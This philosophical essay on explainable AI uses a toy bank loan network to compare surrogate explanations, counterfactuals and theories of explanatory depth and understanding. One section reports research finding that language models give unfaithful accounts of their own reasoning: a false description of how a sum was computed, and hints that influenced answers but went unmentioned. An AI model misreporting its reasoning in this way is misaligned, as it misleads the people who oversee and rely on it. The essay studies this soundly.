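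He gives the example of a council that bans tall buildings. One could scan the councillors' brains before the vote, but it is more useful to know that most of them wanted to protect the area's recreational facilities. He also cites research on a risk assessment tool that American law enforcement agencies use for offenders. The tool uses 137 variables, but researchers could predict its results from little more than a person's age and number of previous convictions. Discovering that such a tool treated Hispanic heritage as a sign of criminality would alone be enough to challenge it in court.

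Zerilli accepts that we sometimes need to know more, most obviously when the brief explanation doesn't predict well or engineers need to repair or improve the system. He also thinks we should expect deeper explanations of very simple systems, whose calculations hardly amount to decisions. He makes another exception for decisions based on a correlation that nobody understands. One medical system linked asthma with recovery from pneumonia, probably because hospitals treat asthmatic patients with pneumonia more aggressively. Someone who knew only that the system "believed" asthma to be a good sign could not judge its recommendations. But the missing knowledge is about hospitals, and Zerilli concedes that even a rich account of a system may not provide such knowledge.

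A more serious difficulty is that a false explanation can predict well. Zerilli imagines a model that predicts reoffending from criminal history and age, both of which correlate with race in most datasets. The model does not use race, but an explanation that cited race might predict its scores accurately. He calls this explanation somewhat misleading but still valuable. It would be much less valuable to a prisoner who used it to contest a score, because the authorities could truthfully deny that the model uses race.

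Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, sets a stricter standard. He argues that a bank that tells an applicant their income was too low has given them a genuine justification only if income drove the decision. This standard seems better, and it doesn't necessarily require looking inside the model. Someone can enter the same prisoner with a shorter criminal record and see whether the score changes, then enter a prisoner of another race with the same age and record and see that it doesn't. So an explanation has to predict what happens when someone deliberately changes one factor, as Woodward's interventionist account requires, not just what happens in the cases that normally occur.

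### A straight line in place of the network

Many post-hoc methods explain a model by means of a surrogate, a simpler model fitted to imitate it. To explain the refusal with LIME, one would fit a linear formula to the network's scores for many slightly altered copies of the application, giving most weight to the most similar copies. If all the changes are small enough, the result for the refused applicant is

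surrogate score = x − 3y + 4

For an income of 40,000 euros and a debt of 30,000 (x = 4, y = 3), the surrogate gives −1, the same score as the network. It also correctly shows how the applicant could get the loan. The surrogate score reaches 2 if the debt falls to 20,000 euros or the income rises to 70,000, and the bank would approve the loan in both cases.

But for someone with an income of 10,000 euros and no debt, the surrogate score is 5, which would mean approval. The network's score is 1, and the bank refuses.

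We can count how often this happens among 60 imaginary applicants, one for each combination of an income from 10,000 to 100,000 euros and a debt from 0 to 50,000, in steps of 10,000. The surrogate predicts the decision correctly for 57 of them, or 95 percent. For the other three, it wrongly predicts that they will get the loan. All three earn no more than 20,000 euros and owe no more than 10,000. Only four of the 60 applicants fit that description, so the surrogate is wrong about three quarters of that group.

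The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objected to surrogates in a 2019 paper whose title begins *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models*. She argued that such an explanation can't be completely faithful to the original model, because then we could use the explanation instead, so it must be wrong about some cases. For important decisions, she recommended models that people can follow from the start, such as small decision trees, which she thought were often about as accurate as opaque ones. Fleisher quotes a similar complaint by Babic and colleagues, who wrote in 2021 that explanations produced afterwards give us only "ersatz understanding" and may have nothing to do with the real reasons for a prediction.

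Rudin's argument works against a surrogate that people apply to every case, but not against one whose limits are stated. The network's score is *exactly* x − 3y + 4 for everybody who owes at least 20,000 euros and no more than they earn. This statement is true even though the formula is false outside these limits. The bank could not use it to replace the network, because it doesn't cover all applicants.

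The difficulty is finding where the formula stops being right. An engineer who understands the two hidden units can see this immediately, because it happens where one of them switches on or off. Without looking inside the model, a clerk could lower the debt step by step and notice that below 20,000 euros, each further reduction raises the score by only a third as much as before. This takes a few minutes with two inputs, but with several hundred it could be practically impossible to find every such limit from outside.

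Whether the formula is correct also depends on what it is supposed to describe. The rival bank's network, which always gives the same scores as the first bank's, computes x − 3y + 4 directly and then adds corrections from its hidden units. For the refused applicant both corrections are 0, so the formula describes exactly how the rival's network reaches −1. In the first bank's network, no part multiplies debt by 3. Instead, debt lowers the score by y through the first unit and by 2y through the second. It is therefore correct to say of both networks that debt counts three times as much as income near this application, but only the rival's network multiplies debt by 3.

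### Useful falsehoods

Fleisher defends surrogates even when they are partly false. He reconstructs the objection to them as the claims that a surrogate computes a different function from the original model, that it does not perfectly reproduce the original's outputs, and that a surrogate with both faults probably doesn't provide much understanding. He accepts the first two claims but rejects the third, because scientists learn a great deal from models that have the same faults.

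The ideal gas law, for example, relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. The model behind it treats molecules as if they took up almost no space and did not attract one another. No such molecules exist, but someone who learns the law still understands gases better. Fleisher also describes a model of vampire bats, which must feed every night and share blood with bats that have found none. Biologists explained how this habit could evolve by modelling it as a game that two bats play repeatedly, in which a bat that shares does better in the long run. Their model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. These assumptions are far from true, but they remove complications that would make the benefit of sharing hard to see.

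Philosophers call deliberate falsehoods of this kind *idealisations*. According to Fleisher, they help us understand complex things by making a model simple enough to follow, by marking what makes no important difference, and by directing attention to the pattern we care about. He argues that LIME does all three. People can work out its formulas by hand. It gives unimportant features a value of zero, or greys out the unimportant parts of an image. It covers only small changes to the input, which he thinks are the most useful for an applicant to know about.

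Fleisher is right that a partly false model can still be useful. But idealisations in physics have an advantage that surrogates often lack. Physicists know well when the ideal gas law is roughly accurate, as Fleisher notes, and they have a more accurate equation for when it isn't. On his account, a false value can mark what doesn't matter because it is so obviously false that any competent user sees its purpose. An applicant who sees a zero next to "income" on a bar chart isn't a competent user in this sense and will probably take the zero literally.

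Consider a person who earns 20,000 euros and owes 30,000. The network gives a score of −2. Since the debt is larger than the income, the first hidden unit outputs 0, and a slightly higher income would not change this. The surrogate for this application is therefore

surrogate score = 4 − 2y

For small changes to this application, the formula agrees with the network perfectly. But it wrongly implies that income doesn't matter and that reducing the debt to 10,000 euros would be enough to get the loan, with a score of 4 − 2 = 2. At that level of debt, the network gives a score of 1 and the bank refuses. An income of 70,000 euros would get the loan even with the debt unchanged. Considering only small changes doesn't help this person, because no small change would be enough.

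So the same method gave one applicant good advice and another bad advice, even though both formulas were faithful to the network near the application they explained. Fleisher says that the benefits of idealisation are only evidence that a model is good, and that the model must also pass the usual tests, such as making accurate predictions. He admits that some current methods may fail these tests, since LIME and another popular method, SHAP, can give different answers about which features mattered most to the same decision.

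Emily Sullivan also rejects Rudin's demand for strict faithfulness, but in a 2024 paper on separating idealisations from deceptive explanations, she argues that researchers have to check whether a particular distortion is a successful idealisation. She found that the leading methods for ranking features and counterfactual explanations both often fell short. Success depends partly on what the explanation is for. The formula x − 3y + 4 is a successful idealisation if it is meant to tell the refused applicant how to get the loan. If a regulator used it to find out how the bank treats people on low incomes, it would be deceptive, even if nobody meant to deceive.

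### Simple rules for a whole model

Páez, in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, prefers surrogates that imitate a whole model, such as short lists of rules and small decision trees. He calls them "toy" surrogates, after the very simple models that scientists use to introduce a subject. He prefers them mainly because explanations of single decisions are fragile. In one study, researchers added the same constant to all the input data. This didn't affect the model's performance, but several explanation methods then attributed its decisions to the wrong features.

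Páez also objects that very similar inputs can receive very different explanations, but this isn't always a fault. Of two people who each earn 40,000 euros, the correct formula is x − y for the one who owes 19,000 and x − 3y + 4 for the one who owes 21,000. The explanations differ because extra debt lowers the network's output three times as much above 20,000 euros as below it.

One of his examples comes from Bastani and colleagues, who extracted a single small decision tree that imitated a random forest, a large collection of decision trees that vote on the answer. The forest classified patients as having a high or low risk of type 2 diabetes. The small tree was less accurate than the forest, but in a test people could use it to answer questions such as which groups of patients were most at risk, and they did better with it than with a list of rules.

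Páez doesn't think toy surrogates are idealisations in either of the usual senses. Scientists introduce some idealisations because they can't yet handle the full details, which they hope to restore later. But a surrogate with its details fully restored would be the original model. Other idealisations keep only the factors that make a difference. Páez argues that toy surrogates can't do this because there are usually many equally accurate ones that rely on different features, and no known truth to decide between them. He concludes that we should judge them as tools, by how well they help particular people use and influence the original model.

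Many surrogates can be equally accurate. One surrogate is the rule that the bank approves a loan if the income is at least twice the debt plus 10,000 euros. This rule gives the right decision for 57 of the 60 imaginary applicants, the same number as the formula x − 3y + 4. But for each extra euro of debt, an applicant needs three more euros of income under the formula and only two under the rule.

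Although the two surrogates are equally accurate on average, each is right about some things and wrong about others, and one can check which. For people who owe more than 20,000 euros, the formula correctly implies that each extra euro of debt requires three more euros of income. According to the rule, our applicant would have to reduce the debt to 15,000 euros instead of 20,000. The clerk could find out which figure is right by rerunning the application once.

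Two of Páez's other examples seem to support Rudin. Jung and colleagues produced a checklist to help judges decide whether to release people before trial. On data from 165,000 cases, a checklist that used only a person's age and any previous failure to appear in court did as well as random forests that used 64 features. Letham and colleagues made short lists of rules for predicting strokes that were about as accurate as one of the opaque models they compared them with. Both groups fitted their rules to data about people, not to the outputs of an opaque model. If a checklist does as well as a random forest, a court can use the checklist and has no opaque model to explain. Surrogates are most useful where simple models do clearly worse than opaque ones, as they often do at recognising images, but there a simple surrogate will probably also be less faithful to the opaque model.

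*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), which concerns the detection of fake reviews, describes a similar dilemma. Explanations that are faithful to the model may be useless to people, while explanations that people like may have little to do with what the model did. This is a real danger, but some explanations avoid both faults. The sentence "you would have got the loan with a debt of 20,000 euros" is both useful and true, because it makes a much narrower claim than a surrogate does.

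### Models that explain themselves

A language model can answer in words when asked how it reached a conclusion. This looks more like a person explaining their reasoning than anything a loan network can do, and might seem to make surrogates unnecessary.

In March 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic reported in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One route through the network estimated the size of the sum. Another worked out the last digit from the 6 and the 9, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done this, it described the method children learn at school, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1, and then add the tens.

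This is a good explanation of why 95 is the right answer, but a false account of how the model got there. Many people would be happy with it as a justification of the answer, which is the kind of explanation Cappelen and Dever want for Lucie. Zerilli argues that we can trust explanations of simple prediction systems partly because these systems aren't sophisticated enough to have deceptive motives. The addition example shows that an explanation can be false without such a motive. The model had presumably learned to calculate and to describe calculations from different examples, and nothing in its training made its descriptions match its calculations.

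Checking this answer could not have revealed the mismatch, because both methods give 95. The researchers had to look inside the model, and they did so by building a surrogate that replaced parts of the network with components that were easier to interpret. They worked out the two routes from the surrogate, then tested their account by intervening on the original model. So the evidence that the model's explanation was false also came from an approximation, but one whose predictions they had checked.

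Other mistakes in models' explanations, such as leaving out an important influence on an answer, can be detected without examining the model's internal workings. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. If a model switched to the answer in the hint, the hint had almost certainly influenced it. In such cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in the reasoning it wrote before answering only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39 percent of the time.

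Some results are more encouraging. Dillon Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained two language models to choose between options such as flats, loans and holidays according to randomly chosen preferences. A model might learn to give much more weight to one feature of a loan than to another. The models were never told these preferences but could describe them fairly accurately, and they became more accurate with practice. Lindsey (2025) inserted a pattern of activity representing a particular concept into models' networks and asked whether they noticed anything unusual. The best models detected and named the concept in about 20 percent of trials.

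These models are no longer the most advanced, so the figures may not apply to newer ones. But the results don't justify treating a model's account of itself as either worthless or reliable. Plunkett and colleagues knew the right answer because they had chosen the preferences, and Lindsey knew it because he had inserted the concept. Someone who asks an ordinary model why it gave a particular answer usually has nothing to check its explanation against.

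### What the explainer has to check

Whether someone must look inside a model before vouching for an explanation depends on what the explanation claims. In the addition example, the claim was about the steps between input and output, and only looking inside the model could show that it was false. In the hint experiments, the question was whether something in the input had made a difference, which the researchers could answer by removing the hint.

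Most of what a bank tells its customers is of the second kind. The clerk can confirm "you would have got the loan with a debt of 20,000 euros" by rerunning the application once. Fleisher says we are in roughly the same position with surrogates as with scientific models in general, and must judge them by how well they predict. Anyone who can query the network can repeat a loan decision as often as they like, which puts the clerk in a better position than biologists who study bats, since they cannot repeat the evolution of vampire bats with one factor changed.

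General claims are harder to verify. If the bank publishes a formula for how it treats all its customers, ordinary testing of the formula may miss mistakes that affect only one small group, such as people on low incomes with little debt. Someone who knows what the model's hidden units do can see where to look for these mistakes. If the network is too large for anyone to understand this way, the bank could make a narrower claim and state which cases it has tested.

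Claims that a factor *never* matters may require something in between. Suppose the bank also feeds each applicant's place of birth into the network and wants to assure people that it has no effect on the score. Reruns can't prove this, because place of birth might still affect the score for some untested combination of inputs. But if every weight that connects it to the rest of the network is 0, it can't affect any score. An auditor can check those weights in the parameter file without knowing what any of the units do. If some of them are not 0, place of birth might still have no effect, because later parts of the network could cancel out or discard its contribution. The auditor would then have to find out how those parts work together.

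A bank should still make the easy checks. The person who earned 20,000 euros and owed 30,000 got bad advice from a formula that matched the network near their application. Before sending such advice, the clerk could enter the recommended debt of 10,000 euros, see that the network still gives a refusal, and then try no debt, which gives a score of 2.

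## Can a single notion of explanation serve both researchers and ordinary users?

The clerk who reruns an application and the engineer who works out what the hidden units do can both say something true about the loan network. Philosophers disagree about whether they are doing the same thing. Some hold that both explain, one more deeply than the other. Others hold that what counts as an explanation depends on the audience, divide explanation into two or more kinds, or would rather drop the word.

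We can compare these positions using two people who ask about the network. The clerk tells the refused applicant, who earns 40,000 euros and owes 30,000, that the bank would have approved the loan at a debt of 20,000. The engineer tells a researcher who studies the network itself what the two hidden units (the surplus unit and the debt unit) measure and how the output combines them.

### Depth is not detail

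If the clerk and the engineer both explain, their explanations may differ in depth. Christopher Hitchcock and James Woodward proposed in 2003 that a generalisation is deeper if it holds under a wider range of changes to the thing we want to explain. They did not count how many other things the generalisation also fits.

The clerk's sentence covers one change. It would be slightly deeper to say that at this income any debt up to 20,000 euros gets the loan, which covers every change in the debt. The approval rule goes further. With income x and debt y in tens of thousands of euros, the bank approves a loan exactly when

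x ≥ y + 2 and x ≥ 3y − 2

This covers every change in either input, but it doesn't show what would happen if somebody forced the debt unit to pass on 0. The engineer's account shows that the applicant's score would rise to 1, which is still a refusal. The approval rule also follows from the engineer's account, so by this measure that account is the deepest of the four.

Depth in this sense depends little on the amount of detail. A full calculation of the applicant's score uses every parameter but describes only one case, while the approval rule covers all cases without mentioning hidden units. Michael Strevens has argued that leaving out details can improve an explanation, as long as what remains guarantees the outcome. At an income of 40,000 euros, any debt above 20,000 euros leads to a refusal. On his view, "the debt was above 20,000 euros" explains the refusal better than "the debt was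 30,000 euros", because the exact figure made no difference.

Buijsman (2022), in *Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI*, defines an explanation in machine learning as a generalisation that shows what happens in counterfactual cases. He considers a generalisation better if its variables are more abstract, its scope is broader or it is more accurate. He thinks a single counterfactual helps only when it suggests a reasonable generalisation.

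For example, suppose the applicant pays off 10,000 euros, as the clerk suggested, but also takes a pay cut of 10,000 euros. The network now gives a score of 1 and the bank refuses again. The clerk's sentence was true, but it assumed an unchanged income. Someone who knew that the income must exceed the debt by at least 20,000 euros would have predicted the second refusal.

Some experimental evidence supports this. Páez reports in *Axe the X in XAI* that van der Waa and colleagues (2021) tested whether people could name the factor behind a system's advice and predict its advice in new situations. People who saw only counterfactuals did no better at either task than people who got no explanation. Rules helped more than counterfactuals, because people who saw them got better at naming the factor. They did not get better at predicting the advice, although one would expect a generalisation to be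 most useful for that task.

Buijsman's criteria can conflict. The rival bank's network has different units but gives the same scores, so it follows the same approval rule. The rule therefore has a broader scope than the engineer's account, which is true of only one network. A researcher who compares how banks lend would prefer the rule, while one who wants to change the first bank's network needs to know about its units. Greater depth also doesn't always help the recipient. When people saw the weights of an apartment-price model, they caught fewer of its mistakes. A single notion that varies in depth can cover both the applicant and the researcher, but it doesn't settle how much depth either needs.

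### Levels of understanding

Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, bases a similar view on an account of understanding. Epistemologists distinguish understanding why something is so from understanding a whole system. Páez argues that the first is a local version of the second. Someone who knows only that greenhouse gases cause global warming can't say what would happen to temperatures if all human activity stopped, or if a volcano erupted on the scale of Krakatoa, because that requires some grasp of how the atmosphere works. Similarly, he argues, understanding one decision requires understanding part of the model, so explanations of single decisions and of whole models provide different levels of the same kind of understanding.

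But his scale doesn't extend down to the clerk. Páez recognises a more limited kind of understanding, which he calls functional. Someone who knows that an alarm clock beeps because its owner set it for seven has functional understanding, while knowing that a circuit has closed is mechanistic understanding. For a machine-learning model, functional understanding means knowing what it is for and which outputs go with which inputs, which is almost the opposite of knowing its functional structure. Páez compares relying on this alone to trusting an oracle. He denies that trying different inputs is genuine counterfactual reasoning, because the few results are a weak basis for generalising.

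He is right about the inputs nobody has tried. But the clerk doesn't need to generalise about the one already tried, because the network gives the same application the same score every time. Someone who worked out the approval rule from outside, which is feasible with two inputs, could also answer any question about what would have happened if the income or the debt had been different. It seems better to rank explanations by the changes they cover than by whether anyone looked inside the model to find them.

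### Different questions, different answers

Perhaps the applicant and the researcher are asking different questions. Bas van Fraassen, in his 1980 book *The Scientific Image*, treated an explanation as an answer to a why-question, which has three parts. The topic is the fact to be explained, such as the refusal. The contrast class contains the alternatives, such as approval. The relevance relation determines what sort of thing would count as a reason. The applicant and the researcher may share a topic and a contrast class but differ in the relevance relation, because the applicant wants to hear about something they could change and the researcher wants to hear about steps inside the network.

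For van Fraassen, an explanation is scientific if it draws on science for its information, whatever its form. On this view, the engineer's account answers a different question from the clerk's, but it isn't more of an explanation.

Räz doubts that every request for an explanation involves a contrast. A loan applicant may ask which figures the bank used, and the answer could reveal a mistyped debt. He adds that a contrast can exclude what most needs explaining. If the applicant asks what they would have to change to get the loan, they take the model for granted, although they might have better reason to ask why the bank uses it at all.

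In *Explanatory pragmatism*, Nyrup and Robinson (2022) call a model or prediction explainable to an audience if someone can give that audience the information it needs to draw certain inferences about it. Which inferences matter depends on the purposes at issue in the conversation, and these need not be the audience's own. Zednik starts from what people in each role want to know, whereas Nyrup and Robinson's account allows a regulator to argue that applicants *should* be able to contest a refusal, even if few of them would think of it.

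Nyrup and Robinson's main case reverses the usual ranking of researchers and users. A team at a military hospital in Beijing built a model to predict whether patients with disorders of consciousness after a brain injury would recover within 12 months. Its predictions were correct for 88 percent of patients in a separate dataset. The model is a linear function of nine features, such as the patient's age and the activity of certain brain areas, so its workings are easy to follow. Neuroscientists can relate the results to earlier studies, and Nyrup and Robinson call the model highly explainable for that purpose.

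The model is less explainable to a doctor who must decide whether to use it in a hospital with a different population. Depression, antidepressants and childhood poverty can all affect activity in one of the brain networks the model relies on, and nobody knows whether this would distort its predictions. A doctor who wants to combine a prediction with a blood test result also doesn't know whether the two reflect the same process in the brain, in which case their agreement adds little, or separate processes, in which case it adds a lot. In this case the researchers can manage with less explanation than the doctors, although the doctors lack knowledge of the brain rather than of the model.

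### What rules out a satisfying falsehood?

A definition of explanation that depends on purposes may count too many things as explanations. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected to van Fraassen in 1987 that, without limits on the relevance relation, almost any fact could explain any other. In Nyrup and Robinson's adaptation of their example, an AI system predicts that a patient will not recover from a coma, and the relatives, who believe in astrology, ask why. If the only purpose is to help them tell a coherent story about the illness, an account of the patient's stars may serve that purpose well.

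Nyrup and Robinson accept that if someone wants only a coherent story, an untrue one could be a good explanation in that context. They find this less alarming than it sounds, because people nearly always want the story to be true as well. They compare "good explanation" with "tall", which also depends on context, since a height of 180 centimetres is tall for a miner and short for a basketball player. We could still criticise someone's purpose in wanting only a coherent story. Doctors have a duty to give truthful information, and offering relatives only a comforting story may be manipulative. Nyrup and Robinson prefer to have that ethical argument openly instead of settling it by definition, partly because some people may think that comfort should come first for a dying patient.

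This reply is better at protecting patients than at defining "explanation". Suppose the bank falsely tells the applicant that it has no money left to lend this month. If the only purpose is to make the applicant leave quietly, Nyrup and Robinson would have to call this a good explanation for a bad purpose. It seems more accurate to say that the bank explained nothing, since the applicant will wrongly infer that the same application would succeed next month.

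The definition need only add that the inferences must be *correct*. The purpose would still determine which inferences matter. One can accept that comfort sometimes matters more than truth and still deny that a comforting falsehood explains anything. Räz similarly argues that an explanation must be both graspable enough and grounded enough in facts to count as one. For example, if someone asks for the smallest change that would get them the loan, the answer depends on where the network's decisions switch from refusal to approval, not on what the person would like to hear.

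### Scientific and everyday explanation

Others think that researchers and users need two kinds of explanation. Durán (2021), in *Dissecting scientific explanation in AI (sXAI)*, separates scientific explanation in AI from other forms. It requires something to be explained, something that explains it, and an explanatory relation between them. He stays neutral between theories of explanation. He also objects that people have long mistaken classifications for explanations. A bank would make this mistake if it told a loan applicant that it refused the loan because the network classified them as a bad risk, since this mostly restates the decision.

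But the structure alone doesn't distinguish an explanation for a researcher from one for an applicant. The clerk's sentence has something to explain (the refusal), something that explains it (the debt) and a relation between them (the bank would have approved the loan if the debt had been smaller). An interventionist would accept this relation as explanatory.

*Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) distinguishes scientific explanations, which give full causes and appeal to general relationships or laws, from everyday explanations, which give only some of the causes of something particular. It concludes that people who ask for explainable AI want everyday explanations. Surprisingly, this includes people who ask how a trained model works in general, because a trained model is also a particular thing. By this standard, the engineer's account of the loan network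 is as much an everyday explanation as the clerk's sentence, while a theory of how all networks learn would come closer to a scientific one. The distinction is reasonable, but it classes both our applicant and our researcher as wanting everyday explanations.

In the same paper, Mittelstadt and colleagues make a more useful point about surrogates, comparing them to scientific models such as Newtonian physics, which engineers use every day although it fails at very large and very small scales. An expert knows roughly where such a model fails, but a layperson who receives it as an explanation may not. Mittelstadt and colleagues borrow the philosopher Mary Hesse's distinction between features that a model shares with its subject, features it doesn't share, and features not yet known to be either.

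For example, the surrogate score x − 3y + 4 gives debt the same effect as the network does near the refused application, but it treats people with low incomes and small debts differently. The clerk doesn't know whether it is right about an applicant nobody has checked. A researcher who knows all this can use the formula to answer many questions without asking anyone, which is why Mittelstadt and colleagues compare such models to a do-it-yourself kit for explanations. An applicant who has only the formula may answer the same questions wrongly because they don't know its limits, but the bank could tell them.

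*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* distinguishes more sharply between "explanation", meaning attempts to make a model's decisions understandable to users, and "interpretation", meaning attempts to find out how the model really works. Attempts at explanation are often unfaithful to what the model computes. The paper recommends separate research programmes, in effect separating a pragmatic level from an epistemic one. Some researchers would analyse models faithfully, without claiming to explain the world, while others would design systems to suit particular communities of users. Qualified experts would verify a system's predictions so that people could rely on those predictions without an explanation of the system's inner workings.

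This would give the researcher what they want, but it is less clear what the applicant would get. Verification might show that the bank's network predicts default well, but the applicant would still not know what to change or whether to complain. The paper gives good reasons to distrust explanations that come from a second, approximate model, but the clerk's sentence came from rerunning the bank's own network. So an explanation meant for a user can also be faithful, and this division leaves little room for such explanations.

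### Four kinds or more

Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, argues that even two kinds are too few. Yao sorts explanations by whether they concern the mechanism or its social setting, and by whether they are particular or general. This gives four types, which one might illustrate with the loan network as follows:

| Type | Purpose | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic (mechanistic, particular) | To expose the inner mechanism | The debt unit gave 1, and the output doubled it |
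| Expectation (mechanistic, general) | To form stable generalisations about the model | Above 20,000 euros, every further 10,000 of debt raises the required income by 30,000 |
| Explication (social, particular) | To make an output understandable | With a debt of 20,000 euros, you would have got the loan |
| Role (social, general) | To justify using the model | The bank uses the network to sort applications, and a loan officer makes the final decision |

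The types differ in the standard by which we should judge them, which depends on what someone wants to change. An engineer who wants to repair the network can use a diagnostic explanation, while a regulator who wants to change how the bank uses the network needs to know its role. An explication succeeds if the recipient understands the network better than before. Yao notes that we can test this separately from whether the explanation is true, and that we can and should require truth as well. Without that requirement, the false story about the bank's lending would be a successful explication.

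Yao also holds that no type of explanation can absorb another, though one may depend on another. For example, we can explain what a computer program does without describing the electrons in the processor. But Räz points out that some explanations make others unnecessary. If we know how a model treats every possible input, we can deduce every counterfactual about its inputs. The approval rule entails the clerk's sentence, so anyone who can use the rule doesn't need the sentence. Both are still worth keeping because a rule with several hundred inputs may be too complicated to grasp, and for many networks nobody has found a rule.

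Role explanations have a different subject from explanations of the network, so a deeper account of the network can't replace them. The applicant couldn't learn from even a complete account of the network that a loan officer makes the final decision. The applicant may need this information more than the researcher does, and may want to use it to ask the officer to reconsider.

Räz is a cautious pluralist. He warns that the variety of theories of scientific explanation doesn't show that explanations in machine learning vary too, because machine learning is not the same as science. He hopes for a limited set of reasonable requests for explanation, each with a limited set of acceptable answers, but admits that nobody has yet identified these sets.

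Räz also describes a dilemma for anyone who explains a model to a layperson. A sketch of the expert's explanation can mislead if nobody says what it leaves out, but explaining everything it omits would cause the overload that the sketch was supposed to prevent. "Your debt was too high" is such a sketch, because it omits both the threshold and the role of income. He suggests offering the sketch together with an expert who can explain what is missing, depending on what the person wants to do. This would work for our applicant, but as he says, it costs much more than sending everybody the same letter.

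### Should we speak of understanding instead?

Páez would avoid the dispute by talking about understanding instead of explanation. In *Axe the X in XAI*, he argues that researchers use the word "explanation" for rules, decision trees, examples and much else, and that no definition will cover them all. These methods share the aim of helping people understand a model. He treats understanding as success in using what one knows. For example, a person who understands a model can say what it would do with other inputs, or can repair, improve or even exploit it. How much they need to know depends on the context. Scientists may need a detailed map of causes, while other people may need only a small decision tree.

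An advantage of this view is that we can test it. We can ask the applicant whether the bank would approve a loan at an income of 30,000 euros and a debt of 20,000. We can ask the researcher which number to change so that the penalty for debt starts at 30,000 euros. If they answer correctly, they understand the network well enough for those purposes.

The tests also show that Páez still faces the problem of different kinds. Someone who believed that the first bank's network had the same units as the rival's would pass any test about applicants' scores but fail the one about changing the penalty, so we still have to decide which test each person should pass. Nyrup and Robinson leave that decision to the purposes of the conversation, and they too explain understanding by the inferences a person can draw, so the choice of word makes little difference between them and Páez.

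The distinction between explanation and understanding matters for the explainer's duties. A bank can't guarantee that an applicant will understand its decision. If it sends a true, clear and relevant letter and the applicant doesn't read it properly, the bank has still explained the decision. If the applicant works out the approval rule from a friend's experiences, they understand the decision, but the bank has explained nothing. The word "explanation" is therefore useful at least in law, where a court deciding whether the bank did its duty has to ask what the bank told the applicant.

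Páez also denies that understanding has to be true in every respect, partly because we can't check many statements about what would have happened. This problem matters less for a fixed network than for history or economics, since anyone who can query the network can change the input and rerun the decision.

### One record for several people

A bank could answer different people's questions about the same decision together. *Explanation for Whom?* (2026) starts with a developer and a regulator who study the same plot of the features that mattered to a model and disagree about whether it explains anything. Researchers usually evaluate such a plot by its relation to the model, such as whether it is faithful or stable. The paper objects that this leaves out the plot's relation to the question someone is asking. It proposes a standard, called hospitality, for the record of a decision. A hospitable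 record contains answers to several legitimate questions about the decision, marks which answer belongs to which question, and shows where the answers diverge.

For the refused loan, such a record might contain these entries:

- *What would have got the applicant the loan?* A debt of 20,000 euros, or an income of 70,000.
- *Which parts of the network produced the score?* The surplus unit gave 1 and the debt unit gave 1, which the output doubled and subtracted.
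- *Would the bank have approved the loan without the penalty for excess debt?* No. The score would have been 1, which is still too low.
- *Does a large debt cause people to default?* The network can't settle this.

The answers about the smaller debt and the penalty seem to conflict. From the clerk's sentence alone, the applicant might conclude that only the penalty stood in the way, although a smaller debt also increases the surplus. Separate letters would hide the apparent conflict, while a shared record would let either reader notice it and ask. A shared record would also make it easier to catch a bank that told the applicant one thing and the regulator another.

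A shared record also makes Räz's dilemma easier to handle, because the applicant's letter could be an extract from the record, with the rest available on request. But somebody has to decide which questions are legitimate, and the bank shouldn't do this alone, because it probably wouldn't volunteer the question of whether place of birth affected the score. With a very large network, the entry about the parts might have to read "unknown". That would be useful for everyone to know, and the applicant could still get a good answer about the smaller debt.

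A bank could combine hospitality with any of the other positions, because hospitality is not a rival definition of explanation. Someone still has to say what makes each entry a good answer.

### What depends on the choice

Several of these disagreements would not change what the clerk or the engineer says. The engineer's account of the two hidden units counts as a scientific explanation for a mechanist, an everyday explanation for Mittelstadt and colleagues, an interpretation in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* and a source of understanding for Páez. Whichever term is used, the researcher learns the same thing from the account, and the engineer needs the same evidence for it.

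Other disagreements have practical consequences. If Buijsman is right, the bank should add a general rule to the clerk's sentence. Nyrup and Robinson would first ask what the applicant should be able to do. A person who can repay 10,000 euros tomorrow may need only the sentence, but someone who plans to apply next year needs the rule. Páez would encourage the bank to give laypeople surrogates, while Mittelstadt and colleagues would do so only if the recipients understood the surrogates' limits. That condition would have helped the person with an income of 20,000 euros and a debt of 30,000, who was misled by a locally faithful formula. If verification replaced explanation, applicants would lose something useful that European law now gives them.

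Despite these disagreements, the applicant and the researcher could share one notion of explanation. In this sense, an explanation is a true account of what an outcome depends on, and it covers the changes that matter to the person's question. The clerk's sentence qualifies if the applicant wants to know how small their debt needed to be. It doesn't qualify as an answer to what would happen if someone changed a hidden unit, whether the researcher or the applicant asks. A role explanation can also qualify, because the applicant's chances may depend on whether a loan officer can overrule the network. The false story about the bank's lending doesn't qualify, even if it satisfies the applicant.
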